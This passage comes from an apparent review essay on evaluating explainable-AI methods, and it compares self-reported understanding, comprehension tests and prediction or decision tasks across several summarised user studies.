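| White-box, interactive | 2.87 | 0.69 |
| Black-box, interactive | 2.31 | 0.64 |
| White-box, static | 1.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Black-box, static | 0.55 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) |

Interactivity raised both test scores and self-ratings. The bar chart raised test scores by between half a question and one question, but barely changed the self-ratings. Cheng and colleagues report a larger effect on the test, 1.09 questions, but that figure fits their other numbers only if they counted the control group among the black-box participants, so the chart's real effect is probably smaller.

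The researchers suggest that the chart revealed how complicated the algorithm was, so people underestimated how well they understood it. If so, self-ratings can be too low as well as too high, and a team that relied on them might drop a helpful chart.

The two measures were also linked to different traits. Participants with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right, though they didn't rate their understanding any higher. Technical literacy was linked only to higher ratings. Participants had reported their own technical literacy too, so some may rate themselves generously on everything. Either way, a company that tested an explanation on technically minded people could get higher self-ratings without better understanding.

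There is weaker evidence that people can prefer the wrong explanation. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, collected 147 responses to an online questionnaire that recommended movies and explained the recommendations in six styles. Participants rated each movie after seeing only the explanation, and again after reading detailed information about the movie. If the two ratings matched, the explanation had helped them judge the movie accurately.

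Participants judged the style that said the movie was similar to others they had watched the most effective, but its two ratings differed by 0.18 points on average, the second-largest gap of the six. The smallest gap, 0.01, was for the style that mentioned circumstances such as the viewer's mood and the weather, which participants had judged second-least effective. However, the differences between the styles' gaps were not statistically significant. An average gap near zero can also hide large errors, because one person who overrates a movie by two points cancels out another who underrates it by two. Zhong and Negre are right that perceived and measured effects may differ, but their data can't show which style works best. Participants' impressions of speed also only partly matched the measurements. They judged the style that mentioned mood and weather the least efficient, and it did take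 them the longest to use. But the style they judged most efficient was only the fourth fastest, and they judged the fastest, which gave the movie's average rating, second-least efficient.

Other studies give a more mixed picture. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, the study of group recommendations, 271 people saw invented groups of five friends who had each rated ten restaurants. A system then picked a restaurant for each group by one of three rules:

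- Additive: the restaurant with the highest total rating.
- Least Misery: the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest, so that nobody is very unhappy.
- Approval Voting: the restaurant with the most ratings above 3.

Participants received either no explanation, a sentence of text, or the text with a bar chart. Combining these three options with three rules gave nine conditions, with about thirty people in each.

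The kind of explanation made no significant difference to tested or self-reported understanding, so the two measures agreed. People without an explanation already got about 69% of the test questions right. According to Waterschoot and colleagues, this was because the table of ratings and the list of earlier picks were enough for most of them.

The choice of rule affected both measures. People who saw Least Misery did better on the test than people who saw Approval Voting, while people who saw Additive rated their understanding higher than people who saw Approval Voting. The study found no significant difference between Least Misery and Additive on either measure, so the results are not evidence that people understand Least Misery best but feel they understand Additive best.

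Waterschoot and colleagues also found that participants rated their understanding lower after the six test questions than before. In between, the participants had tried to use what they thought they knew, while the explanation remained available and the system stayed the same.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrate their understanding of everyday objects, and in 2002 they named this overconfidence the "illusion of explanatory depth". *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their original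 understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start.

The same seems to happen with AI. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in non-technical users who had seen explanations of individual predictions. According to Shymanski and colleagues, these users overestimated how well the explanations helped them understand the system, and rated their understanding lower after a test.

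Rozenblit and Keil found much less of the illusion for other kinds of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (2011), it was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and greatly diminished for facts, such as national capitals, and for stories, such as the plots of movies. A likely reason is that people can check at once whether they know a fact, such as the capital of Peru, but may not notice a gap in their understanding of a familiar object, such as a zipper, until they try to explain how it works.

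In the loan example, asking which feature counted most against the applicant is more like asking for the name of a capital city, while asking how the model decides is more like asking how a zipper works. So self-ratings are probably least reliable for broad statements such as "I understand how the loan model works", which researchers tend to use. People should rate themselves more accurately on a narrower statement, such as "I know which feature counted most". But researchers might as well ask them to name the feature, especially since people who misread an explanation can be just as confident as people who read it correctly.

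However, a high score on such narrow questions doesn't rule out the illusion. A participant who correctly names existing debt may still wrongly believe they know how the model weighs debt against income.

Part of the illusion may come from the wording of the rating. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that when people are asked how well they understand a zipper, they think about what it is for, and consider its mechanism only once they have to explain it. They had 83 students go through a similar procedure with a zipper and a manual air pump, and told some of them from the start to rate only their knowledge of the physical mechanism. Those students' ratings dropped considerably less. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives an everyday example of the same ambiguity. Someone who picks up a Bluetooth speaker and asks "How does this work?" usually wants to know how to connect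 their phone, not how short-range radio works.

The statement "I understand how the model works" is ambiguous. One applicant may agree because they know they should pay off some debt, and another because they think they know how the model calculates its scores. Madsen and Gregor even combine the two kinds of understanding in one statement, in which people say that they can use the system although they "may not know exactly how the system works". Researchers could easily remove some of the error in self-ratings by saying which kind of understanding they mean.

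The drop in ratings after a test also doesn't necessarily mean that people have discovered particular gaps in their understanding of the AI system. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three studies and found that explaining one thing, such as a zipper, makes people less sure that they understand something unrelated. A hard test may likewise just make people more modest in general. The lower rating could even be the less accurate one, which can only be checked by comparing the ratings with the test scores.

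### What ratings are useful for

Satisfaction still matters, because people learn nothing from an explanation that they stop reading. Hoffman and colleagues note that an explanation can overwhelm people with details or make them reluctant to ask questions because they feel ignorant. Even a correct and complete explanation could fail in practice for these reasons, and low ratings would be an early sign of that. The best evidence would be whether people keep using the system, but as Zhong and Negre note, measuring that takes a long experiment, so most researchers ask about satisfaction instead.

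High ratings are less reassuring because people also rated the empty explanations highly. Shymanski and colleagues mention research suggesting that such explanations can lead to misplaced trust. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which ratings poorly predicted how well people worked with an AI system.

Experts' ratings may be more useful. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge some evidence for this, and limit their own results to people who know little about machine learning or the task. Experts can compare an explanation with what they already know. A loan officer, for example, might notice that the explanation leaves out a missed payment, which a member of the public would have no reason to expect. But the expertise has to be in the right subject. In the admissions study, technically literate participants rated themselves higher but did not score higher. A loan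 officer who finds the explanation convincing may also still be wrong about what the model did.

Ratings are most informative next to test scores, because together they can show who is overconfident, provided researchers can compare the two. Waterschoot and colleagues report an average of 72% on the test and 5.5 on a 7-point rating scale. Those averages don't show whether the participants were overconfident, because a rating of 5.5 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage.

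Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking participants to rate their confidence in each prediction they make about the AI. If participants give their confidence as a percentage, researchers can compare it directly with their accuracy. For example, participants who are 90% sure of their answers on average but right only 60% of the time are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Individual results need more caution, particularly on short tests. Someone who understands the explanation fairly well may get two of six questions wrong through bad luck, and will then look overconfident. A well-known finding is that most non-experts overestimate their abilities, but *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes some of this effect to regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to average the next time. Researchers dispute how much of the effect this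 explains. Group averages are safer because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

The comparison can also show that people understand more than they think, as may have happened with the bar chart in the admissions study. A rejected loan applicant who underestimates their own understanding might notice that the bank used the wrong figure for their debts, but not complain because they assume they misunderstood.

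## Tests with factual questions about the explanation

The argument that user studies can be objective relies more on comprehension tests than on any other method, so it matters how researchers build these tests and what the scores can mean.

### Building a test

In the loan example, the feature-importance explanation gave existing debt −40, time in job −15 and income +20. A researcher could test whether people understand it in seven steps:

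1. List what the explanation contains. Debt and time in job counted against the applicant, income counted in their favour, and debt had the largest effect.
2. List what readers might wrongly take from it, such as how far the applicant would have to reduce their debts to get the loan.
3. Write questions that these two lists settle, with "the explanation doesn't show this" among the options.
4. Write the answer key before anyone takes the test.
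5. Try the questions on a few people who won't take part in the main study, and fix any that they find unclear.
6. Assign participants at random either to see the explanation or to see only the application and the decision. Shuffle the questions and the answer options.
7. Mark every form with the same key, and report each group's score with its margin of error.

The pilot in step 5 can catch questions with more than one defensible answer, such as "Which feature mattered second most?" If all the features are ranked by size, the answer is income. But a reader who is thinking about why the bank refused the loan may consider only the features that counted against the applicant and answer "time in job". That reader would lose a mark despite having understood the explanation.

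Participants who see no explanation can't say what counted most "according to the explanation", so the researcher has to ask everyone what counted most in the model's decision.

### Guessing and prior knowledge

Some participants will choose the right option by luck. Suppose a share *c* of them know the answer and the rest pick at random among *k* options. The expected score is then *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*, and solving for *c* gives the usual correction for guessing:

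*c* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

If 70% of participants answer a four-option question correctly, the score corrected for guessing is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. This means about 60% knew the answer, and a quarter of the other 40% guessed it. When two groups answer the same questions, each with *k* options, the correction multiplies the gap between their scores by *k*/(*k* − 1), so it never changes which group did better.

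People who don't know an answer rarely guess as evenly as the formula assumes. If they can rule out an obviously wrong option, the correction is too small. If they all misread the explanation in the same way, they may score worse than chance, which makes the corrected score negative. A negative score suggests that the explanation misleads people or that the answer key is wrong.

The correction also doesn't account for people who knew the answer before they saw the explanation. Education researchers have long known that students can answer some multiple-choice questions about a passage without reading it, by using general knowledge or clues in the options. The loan test may have the same problem, since most people know that lenders dislike debt.

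Suppose 80% of the people with the explanation name debt, compared with 65% of the people without it. Correcting for guesses among three features lowers the 80% to 70%, but the explanation added only 15 percentage points. If it confused nobody who would otherwise have been right, it helped 0.15/0.35, or about 43%, of the people who would otherwise have been wrong. This is the same formula with the no-explanation group's score in place of 1/*k*.

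Waterschoot and colleagues' study of group recommendations included some participants who saw no explanations, and they did about as well as the others. Without them, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations with the high scores. None of the five studies below reports a group without explanations, so their scores show how much people got right with an explanation, but not how much the explanation helped.

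### Reading too much into an explanation

Most comprehension tests cover only information that the explanation contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) also asked about information it did not contain. Their 200 participants were online workers in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read explanations of a model that used seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index, to predict whether a patient had a high risk of a chronic disease. About half the participants were given a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted measurements, and the rest were given a decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no tests.

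Each participant saw four kinds of explanation in random order:

- Feature importance: a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement across all patients.
- Decision surface: a chart of how the prediction for one patient changes as two measurements vary.
- Counterfactual: a sentence giving the smallest change to two measurements that would have reversed a patient's prediction.
- Model architecture: the model itself, as an equation with a table of weights or as a diagram of the tree.

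Each explanation was about a different disease and patient, so that participants couldn't carry over what they had learned from one to the next. With the explanation still on the screen, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement could be judged true or false from the explanation, and the correct response to the other was always "cannot infer". For instance, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on BMI, but not whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk. Xuan and colleagues had refined the wording in pilots with 12 researchers and 15 online workers.

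| Explanation | Right about information it contained | The same, corrected for guessing | Recognised that information was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | 78% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | 52% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 30% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | 25% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients of the study's statistical model. Three of the four shares in the last column are below 33%, the share people would get by picking at random from the three options. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight, although it was the right answer four times.

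That reluctance makes the corrected scores doubtful too. If people who didn't know an answer chose only between true and false, they had a one in two chance of guessing correctly, and the corrected scores would fall to 6% for counterfactuals and zero for model architecture. Participants did sometimes choose "cannot infer", so the real figures are probably between these and the original corrected scores.

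Participants' confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, suggest that they avoided the option not only because people expect quiz questions to have answers. Someone who picked an answer just because of that expectation would have little reason to feel sure of it. On the statements about missing information, people who answered wrongly were more confident than people who answered correctly, though the difference was significant only for feature importance and model architecture. On the statements about information that was there, people who answered correctly were more confident for all four kinds of explanation.

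Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people over-interpret explanations in general. Only counterfactuals differed significantly from the other kinds of explanation on missing information, so the pattern is based largely on one kind out of four. Each kind also had its own statements, and some of these may have been harder. Participants who did well on the information that was present did not do significantly better or worse on the information that was missing.

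The participants rated decision surfaces and feature importance easiest to understand, which matches their scores on questions about what those explanations contained. But fewer than a quarter of them noticed what the explanations left out, and their ratings alone would not have shown this.

### Teaching people what an explanation leaves out

In a follow-up, *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first looked for the cause of these errors. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation lacked information they needed, the interviewees rarely said so and instead reasoned from assumptions about how the explanation worked.

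An individual conditional expectation (ICE) explanation is a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature changed. All nine interviewees took the curve's slope or shape as a sign of how important the feature was to the current score, which the curve doesn't show. They could give reasons for their answers, so quiz habits alone probably don't explain the earlier results. But an interviewer's question, like a quiz question, implies that there is an answer.

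Giving the interviewees all three explanations side by side didn't reliably correct their mistakes, and neither did a chatbot that fetched the right explanation for each question. Some interviewees treated the extra explanations as confirmation of what they already believed. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and then shows an explanation that can.

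They tested this chatbot with 316 people in six groups. Three groups studied feature-importance explanations of individual decisions, and three studied ICE curves. For each kind, one group saw only the explanation and a short note about its purpose, another used a version of the chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full chatbot. Everyone practised on two sample applicants, and the chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each. The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked five questions about each of two new applicants. Participants could answer four of the ten questions from the explanation, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

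| Group | Feature importance: right on answerable questions | Feature importance: recognised unanswerable questions | ICE: recognised unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full chatbot | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With ICE curves, the full chatbot also raised scores on the answerable questions, by 13.4 points over the explanation alone.

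People who had used the full chatbot did better on both the answerable questions and those where "cannot tell" was correct, so they had learned to tell the two kinds apart. A test with only one kind couldn't have shown this. A higher overall score alone could have meant that participants just chose "cannot tell" more often, because the chatbots had repeatedly told them that an explanation couldn't answer their question. Someone who chose it every time would score 60% overall, more than either explanation-only group, but would get every answerable question wrong.

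Part of the gain may come from extra practice, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the explanation-only groups about 10. Practice time can't explain the gap between the two versions of the chatbot, since their users spent almost the same amount of time. Xuan and colleagues report that overall accuracy for feature importance rose from 49.3% to 76.0%, but the separate scores imply a rise from about 44% to about 72%, which is a similar gain.

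The groups' ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly, so a survey would have missed an improvement of 37 to 44 points in recognising what an explanation can't show.

### Remembering, looking up and understanding

A common objection to factual tests is that people can recall an explanation without understanding it. Sokol and Vogt (2024) write in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that objective measures of people's knowledge can quantify how well they retain, transfer and recall the information in an explanation. Retention and recall are forms of memory, while transfer means applying what one has learned to a new case. The chatbot study tested transfer, because participants had to interpret explanations for applicants they had not seen before. Other tests rely more on memory, or require neither memory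 nor understanding.

A study of sentence order in explanations depends heavily on memory. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, showed 122 people recommendations for a film screening, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each came with six sentences on matters such as price, access and availability, and only their order varied. Participants had earlier written comments about four other offers, and software had used the comments to build a profile of the kinds of information each person emphasised. The four orders followed the participant's own profile, a different participant's profile, the average profile of everyone else, and the choice of a language model that had seen the participant's profile and the sentences.

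Once participants had finished reading, the explanation disappeared and they answered two multiple-choice questions. For the first they had to give a fact, and for the second they had to combine at least two pieces of information. There were eight questions across the four recommendations, and Munduku and Negre had fixed the answer key beforehand. Every participant saw each order once, and the researchers varied which order went with which recommendation so that an easy recommendation wouldn't favour one order.

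| Order of sentences | Factual questions | Combining questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own profile | 89.3% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| Language model | 81.1% | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Another participant's profile | 72.1% | 59.8% | 66.0% |
| Average profile | 68.9% | 59.0% | 63.9% |

Munduku and Negre acknowledge that the scores mix comprehension with short-term memory. People may have understood the sentences equally well in any order but remembered more when the information they cared about came first. The combining questions don't rule this out, because someone who has forgotten one of the two facts can't combine them. Repeating the test with the explanation still visible would help separate the two effects. That version would be more realistic for a rejected loan applicant, who can reread the bank's letter, while the original is more realistic for someone who hears an explanation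 over the phone and has to remember it.

In this study, self-reports agreed with the test results. With their own order, 63.1% of participants fully agreed that they had understood the information, compared with 32.8% to 44.3% for the other orders. But the sentences described the recommended activities, not how a system had chosen them. The study is therefore evidence about how people take in a short text, and much weaker evidence that they can understand an AI system.

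*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let participants look up the answers during the test. Thirty lay people used two chatbots to answer questions about a model that predicts diabetes, nine with each chatbot. Both chatbots drew on the same explanations and differed only in the software that handled the conversation. The headline figures are 92.1% correct with the new chatbot and 59.0% with the older one, but they exclude questions that participants said they were unable to answer. Counting those as wrong gives 84.1% and 53.3%.

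Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that people understand the model better, which seems too generous. Their questions included the highest value of a feature in the data, the model's prediction for a given patient, and the most important feature in that prediction. Participants could answer these by asking the chatbot and copying its reply.

In one conversation with the older chatbot, a user asked what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then "What if it was 105?" The chatbot kept glucose at 50 and set the patient's BMI to 105. A participant who copied that answer would have been marked wrong even if they had understood the reply. The scores measure how well a person and a chatbot can find information together, which is useful when choosing a chatbot. To measure what the person had understood, the researchers would have had to take the chatbot away before the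 test, as the study of the credit card model did.

A test can also be too easy to separate people who understand from people who don't. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested a website called ELIA, which presents analyses of a language model's inner workings as charts with AI-written explanations. Eighteen computer science students answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three main pages. Novices averaged 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and suggest that the website made the material accessible to people at every level.

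The novices got less than half a question wrong on average, so the test was too easy to reveal much difference in understanding. The correlation was 0.30, but with 18 people it needed to be about 0.47 to be significant. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context. The website may well help novices, but a harder test that included a group who saw the charts without the AI-written text would provide better evidence.

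### The researcher's choice of questions

A researcher who wants a high score can ask easy questions. Every test involves choosing how hard the questions should be, but researchers can make that choice easy to examine. They can start by publishing the questions and giving reasons for the answers they count as correct.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* includes the full list of statements, so readers can dispute any they think are wrong. For one disputable statement, participants saw the whole decision tree and had to judge whether blood pressure had the most impact on a patient's prediction. The paper lists "cannot infer" as the correct answer, on the grounds that a feature's importance depends on a separate statistical calculation, not on its place in the tree. But participants could work out from the tree that raising this patient's blood pressure to 130 would reverse the prediction,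 while raising their BMI to 38 would not, and could reasonably conclude that blood pressure was the most influential feature.

The published results give another reason to look closely at the questions. Participants who did better on a separate test of graph reading scored slightly worse on the statements about information in the explanations (a correlation of −0.20). Three of the explanations used charts, diagrams or tables, so one would expect better graph readers to score higher if those statements measured how well people read the explanations.

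Researchers can also limit their own influence by listing the possible questions and choosing among them at random. For example, an explanation with six features supports six questions about whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and 15 about which of two features had the larger effect. If a researcher randomly picks ten of these 21 questions, a participant's score can be used to estimate how many of the 21 they could answer. A sceptic can randomly pick another ten and should get a similar average from similar people.

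Nguyen and colleagues drew most of their questions at random from a published pool, and based the pool's categories on a question bank that other researchers had compiled from interviews with practitioners. Someone still has to decide what goes into the pool, and a pool made up entirely of lookup questions would produce a repeatable score that is a poor measure of understanding. But critics can dispute what is in a published pool, and with random selection they don't have to wonder whether the researcher kept only the questions that people got right.

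### Full marks on a false explanation

In the postcode case, where the explanation wrongly gives existing debt as the reason for the decision, everyone who reads it carefully gets full marks but forms a false belief about the decision. Better questions about the explanation can't fix this, because the participants have made no mistake in reading it.

The size of the problem depends on how often explanations are wrong, which the comprehension test doesn't measure. If 90% of refused applicants understand their explanation, and it names the true main reason in 80% of refusals, then only about 72% of refused applicants will learn the true main reason from it, assuming false explanations are as easy to understand as true ones.

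Xuan and colleagues avoided the problem in their first study by using models simple enough to read directly, which let them check every explanation against the model. They could then rule out a faulty explanation as the cause when a participant answered incorrectly. The follow-up on credit card limits used a neural network, which is much harder to check explanations against. Its participants learned what their explanations could and couldn't show, but their scores are not evidence that the explanations described the network correctly.

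ELIA's developers used software to compare statements in the AI-written text with the data behind the charts. On the page about which words in a prompt influenced the output, 23 of 204 statements did not match the data. A student who understood every sentence on that page could therefore have learned several false things. The check showed only that the other statements matched the analysis, which may itself misdescribe the language model. Nguyen and colleagues similarly concede that their chatbot can accurately repeat misleading output from an explanation method.

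Sokol and Vogt therefore recommend that researchers rely mainly on algorithms to check the method that generates explanations, and use studies with people to test how well the explanations are presented and communicated. That seems right as a general rule, since participants usually can't see inside the model. But Sokol and Vogt also suggest that new methods for generating counterfactuals would need only algorithmic checks, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. That seems premature, given the results of *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, which Sokol co-wrote. Participants in that study judged only 53% of the statements about the counterfactuals' content correctly, even though the counterfactuals were entirely faithful to the model.

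## Tasks that require predicting or using the AI system

Comprehension tests check whether people understand an explanation, but not whether they can use it. To test this, researchers give participants a task that involves the AI system. In a prediction task, participants predict what the system will do, and researchers score their answers against what it does. In a decision task, participants make their own decision with the system's help, and researchers score it against the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid the loan. Researchers also use the true outcome to score tasks in which participants look for the system's errors.

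Unlike comprehension tests, these tasks can reveal that an explanation is false. In the postcode case, careful readers would predict the model's next refusals badly, because they would look at debts while the model used postcodes.

### Accuracy with and without the explanation

The usual measure is the gain in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a researcher shows 100 people the loan model's decisions on ten applicants and gives half of the people an explanation of each decision. Everyone then predicts the model's decisions on 20 new applicants. The group without explanations gets 62% right and the group with them gets 74%, a gain of 12 percentage points. If individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the gain is 15 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 3 points, so the true gain is probably between 6 and 18 points.

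The 74% means little by itself. If the model approves 14 of the 20 applicants, someone who knows nothing about it and always answers "approved" scores 70%.

The researcher also has to decide whether participants may see the explanation of the case they are predicting. In the loan example, the feature scores of −40, −15 and +20 add up to a negative number, which reveals that the loan was refused. Participants could get every prediction right by adding the scores, without learning anything that would help them predict the decision for an applicant whose explanation they can't see.

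### Predicting what an agent will do

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) study agents, which are AI systems that take one action after another to collect rewards. Gyevnar and Towers, who object that self-reports reveal only opinions, also suspect that ratings depend more on who the participants are and how the researcher words the questions. They would still collect ratings, mainly to compare them with performance, but would base the evaluation on tasks like these:

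| Task | What participants work out | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | What the agent will do next | May be easy to guess; hard to set up when the agent has very many possible actions; reveals little about long-term plans |
| Goal prediction | Which of several goals the agent is working towards | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal prediction | What the agent is trying to achieve in its next few actions | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
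| Counterfactual prediction | What change in the situation would make the agent act differently | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |

Most of these tasks are also unsuitable for testing some types of explanation. For example, researchers can't use next-action prediction to test an explanation that names the next action, and a counterfactual explanation usually contains the answer to a counterfactual question.

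Sub-goal prediction poses the most serious problem for the argument that user studies can be objective. Researchers have a record of the agent's next action, and they know its goal because they chose its rewards. But to identify its sub-goals, they might have to label its behaviour by hand, according to Gyevnar and Towers. Scores would then partly measure how much participants agreed with the researchers.

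Gyevnar and Towers also propose measuring how well people and agents work together, for example by their joint score or by how often their actions conflict. They note that a team may do well without any explanation, and that conflicts are hard to measure. Timing people is easy, but the results are very noisy. They recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation. This group could instead receive a plain description of the agent's next action.

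*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies goal prediction to the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers trained four agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred online participants saw moments from the game, each with an explanation of an agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, and random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

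| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants with at least 3 of 4 right | Average rating of how well it helped them understand the goal (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over its next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
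| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

About 5% of people would get at least three of four questions right by guessing, so only participants who saw the videos clearly exceeded that rate. Participants who saw the chart of expected rewards beat chance overall because of one goal, losing a life, which they identified correctly 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from the minus signs. On the other three goals they were close to chance.

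Participants were confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were right. Confidence was somewhat informative with the videos, where 57% of the confident answers were right, compared with 46% of the rest. With the other three kinds of explanation, 29% of the confident answers were right, compared with 28% of the rest. Participants' ratings of the explanations were no better a guide to how well they did, since they rated the sentence naming the next action almost as highly as the video but did 24 points worse with it.

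The study had no group without explanations, but the sentence naming the next action is close to the plain description that Gyevnar and Towers suggest giving such a group. The study itself may have caused some of the low scores. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and Towers and colleagues did not check whether participants were still paying attention after the opening questions.

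### Learning with explanations, predicting without them

Two earlier studies removed the explanations before the final test. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested six methods of producing heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI classifier. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. One comparison group never saw heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, in case any extra picture made people more attentive.

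Colin and colleagues scored each type of heatmap by dividing the accuracy of the group that saw it by that of the group that saw none. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, the best score was 1.34, or about 82% correct instead of 62%. For one that identified leaves, it was 1.13, or about 85% instead of 75%. For one that often confused two species of fox, none of the heatmaps helped. The unrelated heatmaps scored between 0.94 and 1.02, so extra attention doesn't explain the gains.

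The heatmaps may have failed with the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which properties of those parts. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape or their width. Some of the least useful heatmaps also scored best on a common computed metric of faithfulness.

The classifier had mislabelled half of the husky, wolf and fox images, so participants couldn't do well just by recognising the animal. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) dealt with prior knowledge by measuring it. Participants first predicted, without help, whether a model would put various people's incomes above or below $50,000. They then learned about the model, either by choosing questions in a chat window or by reading a report that contained all the explanations.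 Finally, they predicted the model's outputs for the original people again.

The two groups started out about equal, and the chat group did significantly better at the end. Self-reported understanding did not differ. However, the analysis covered only 107 of the 200 participants. Some were excluded because they justified a prediction by an attribute that the explanations always presented as the least important. Mindlin and colleagues treated this as a sign of inattention, but some of those people may have tried and misunderstood, so excluding them could hide cases where the explanations failed.

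### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

A prediction task requires people to study the AI system, whereas at work they have something else to do and may barely glance at an explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this difference matters. The paper calls prediction tasks "proxy tasks" because they stand in for the decisions people will actually make.

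Participants in both online experiments saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants could sometimes see errors, as when the AI listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

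In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Some had no help, some saw the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI's answer: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
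| Judging the food: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judging the food: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

The results of the prediction task did not suggest that people would catch more of the AI's errors with similar plates than with ingredients. When the explanations contained errors, people predicted the AI's answer correctly 40% of the time with similar plates and 41% with ingredients. The study probably had enough participants, since one of that size should have revealed a gap anywhere near 15 points.

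In the second experiment, people trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although they caught fewer of its errors. They rated their understanding about the same for both. As in the studies of placebic explanations, a researcher who relied on ratings would have missed the difference in performance, and one who relied on preference would have chosen the explanation that helped people catch fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

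They suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People in the prediction task had to work through the explanations, found the ingredient lists more demanding, and preferred the similar plates. People judging the food could avoid that effort by going along with the AI. In a third study, 11 people judged the food while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as most people in the prediction task had. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more closely, though with so few people this is only suggestive.

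The study shows that prediction scores can fail to carry over to decisions, which is enough to refute the claim that a factual score settles whether an explanation is good. It can't show how often this happens, because it used only two kinds of explanation and one simulated AI. The score of 64% is a fact about what people could do when they had to study the explanations, but it doesn't establish which explanation works better for someone deciding what to eat. Comprehension tests probably have the same limitation, since they also direct people's attention to the explanation.

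The weaker conclusion, that a user study can give an objective result about understanding, still holds. Buçinca and colleagues themselves used a user study with a known answer, the fat content of the food, to show what the prediction task had missed.

### Following advice without deciding better

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues found in *Evaluating XAI* (2021) that a factual question, a prediction and a decision can give different results for similar explanations. Their participants imagined that they had diabetes, and a fictitious system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group received rule-based explanations, such as the temperature at which the advice would have changed. Another received two similar past situations, one for each kind of advice. A third received no explanations.

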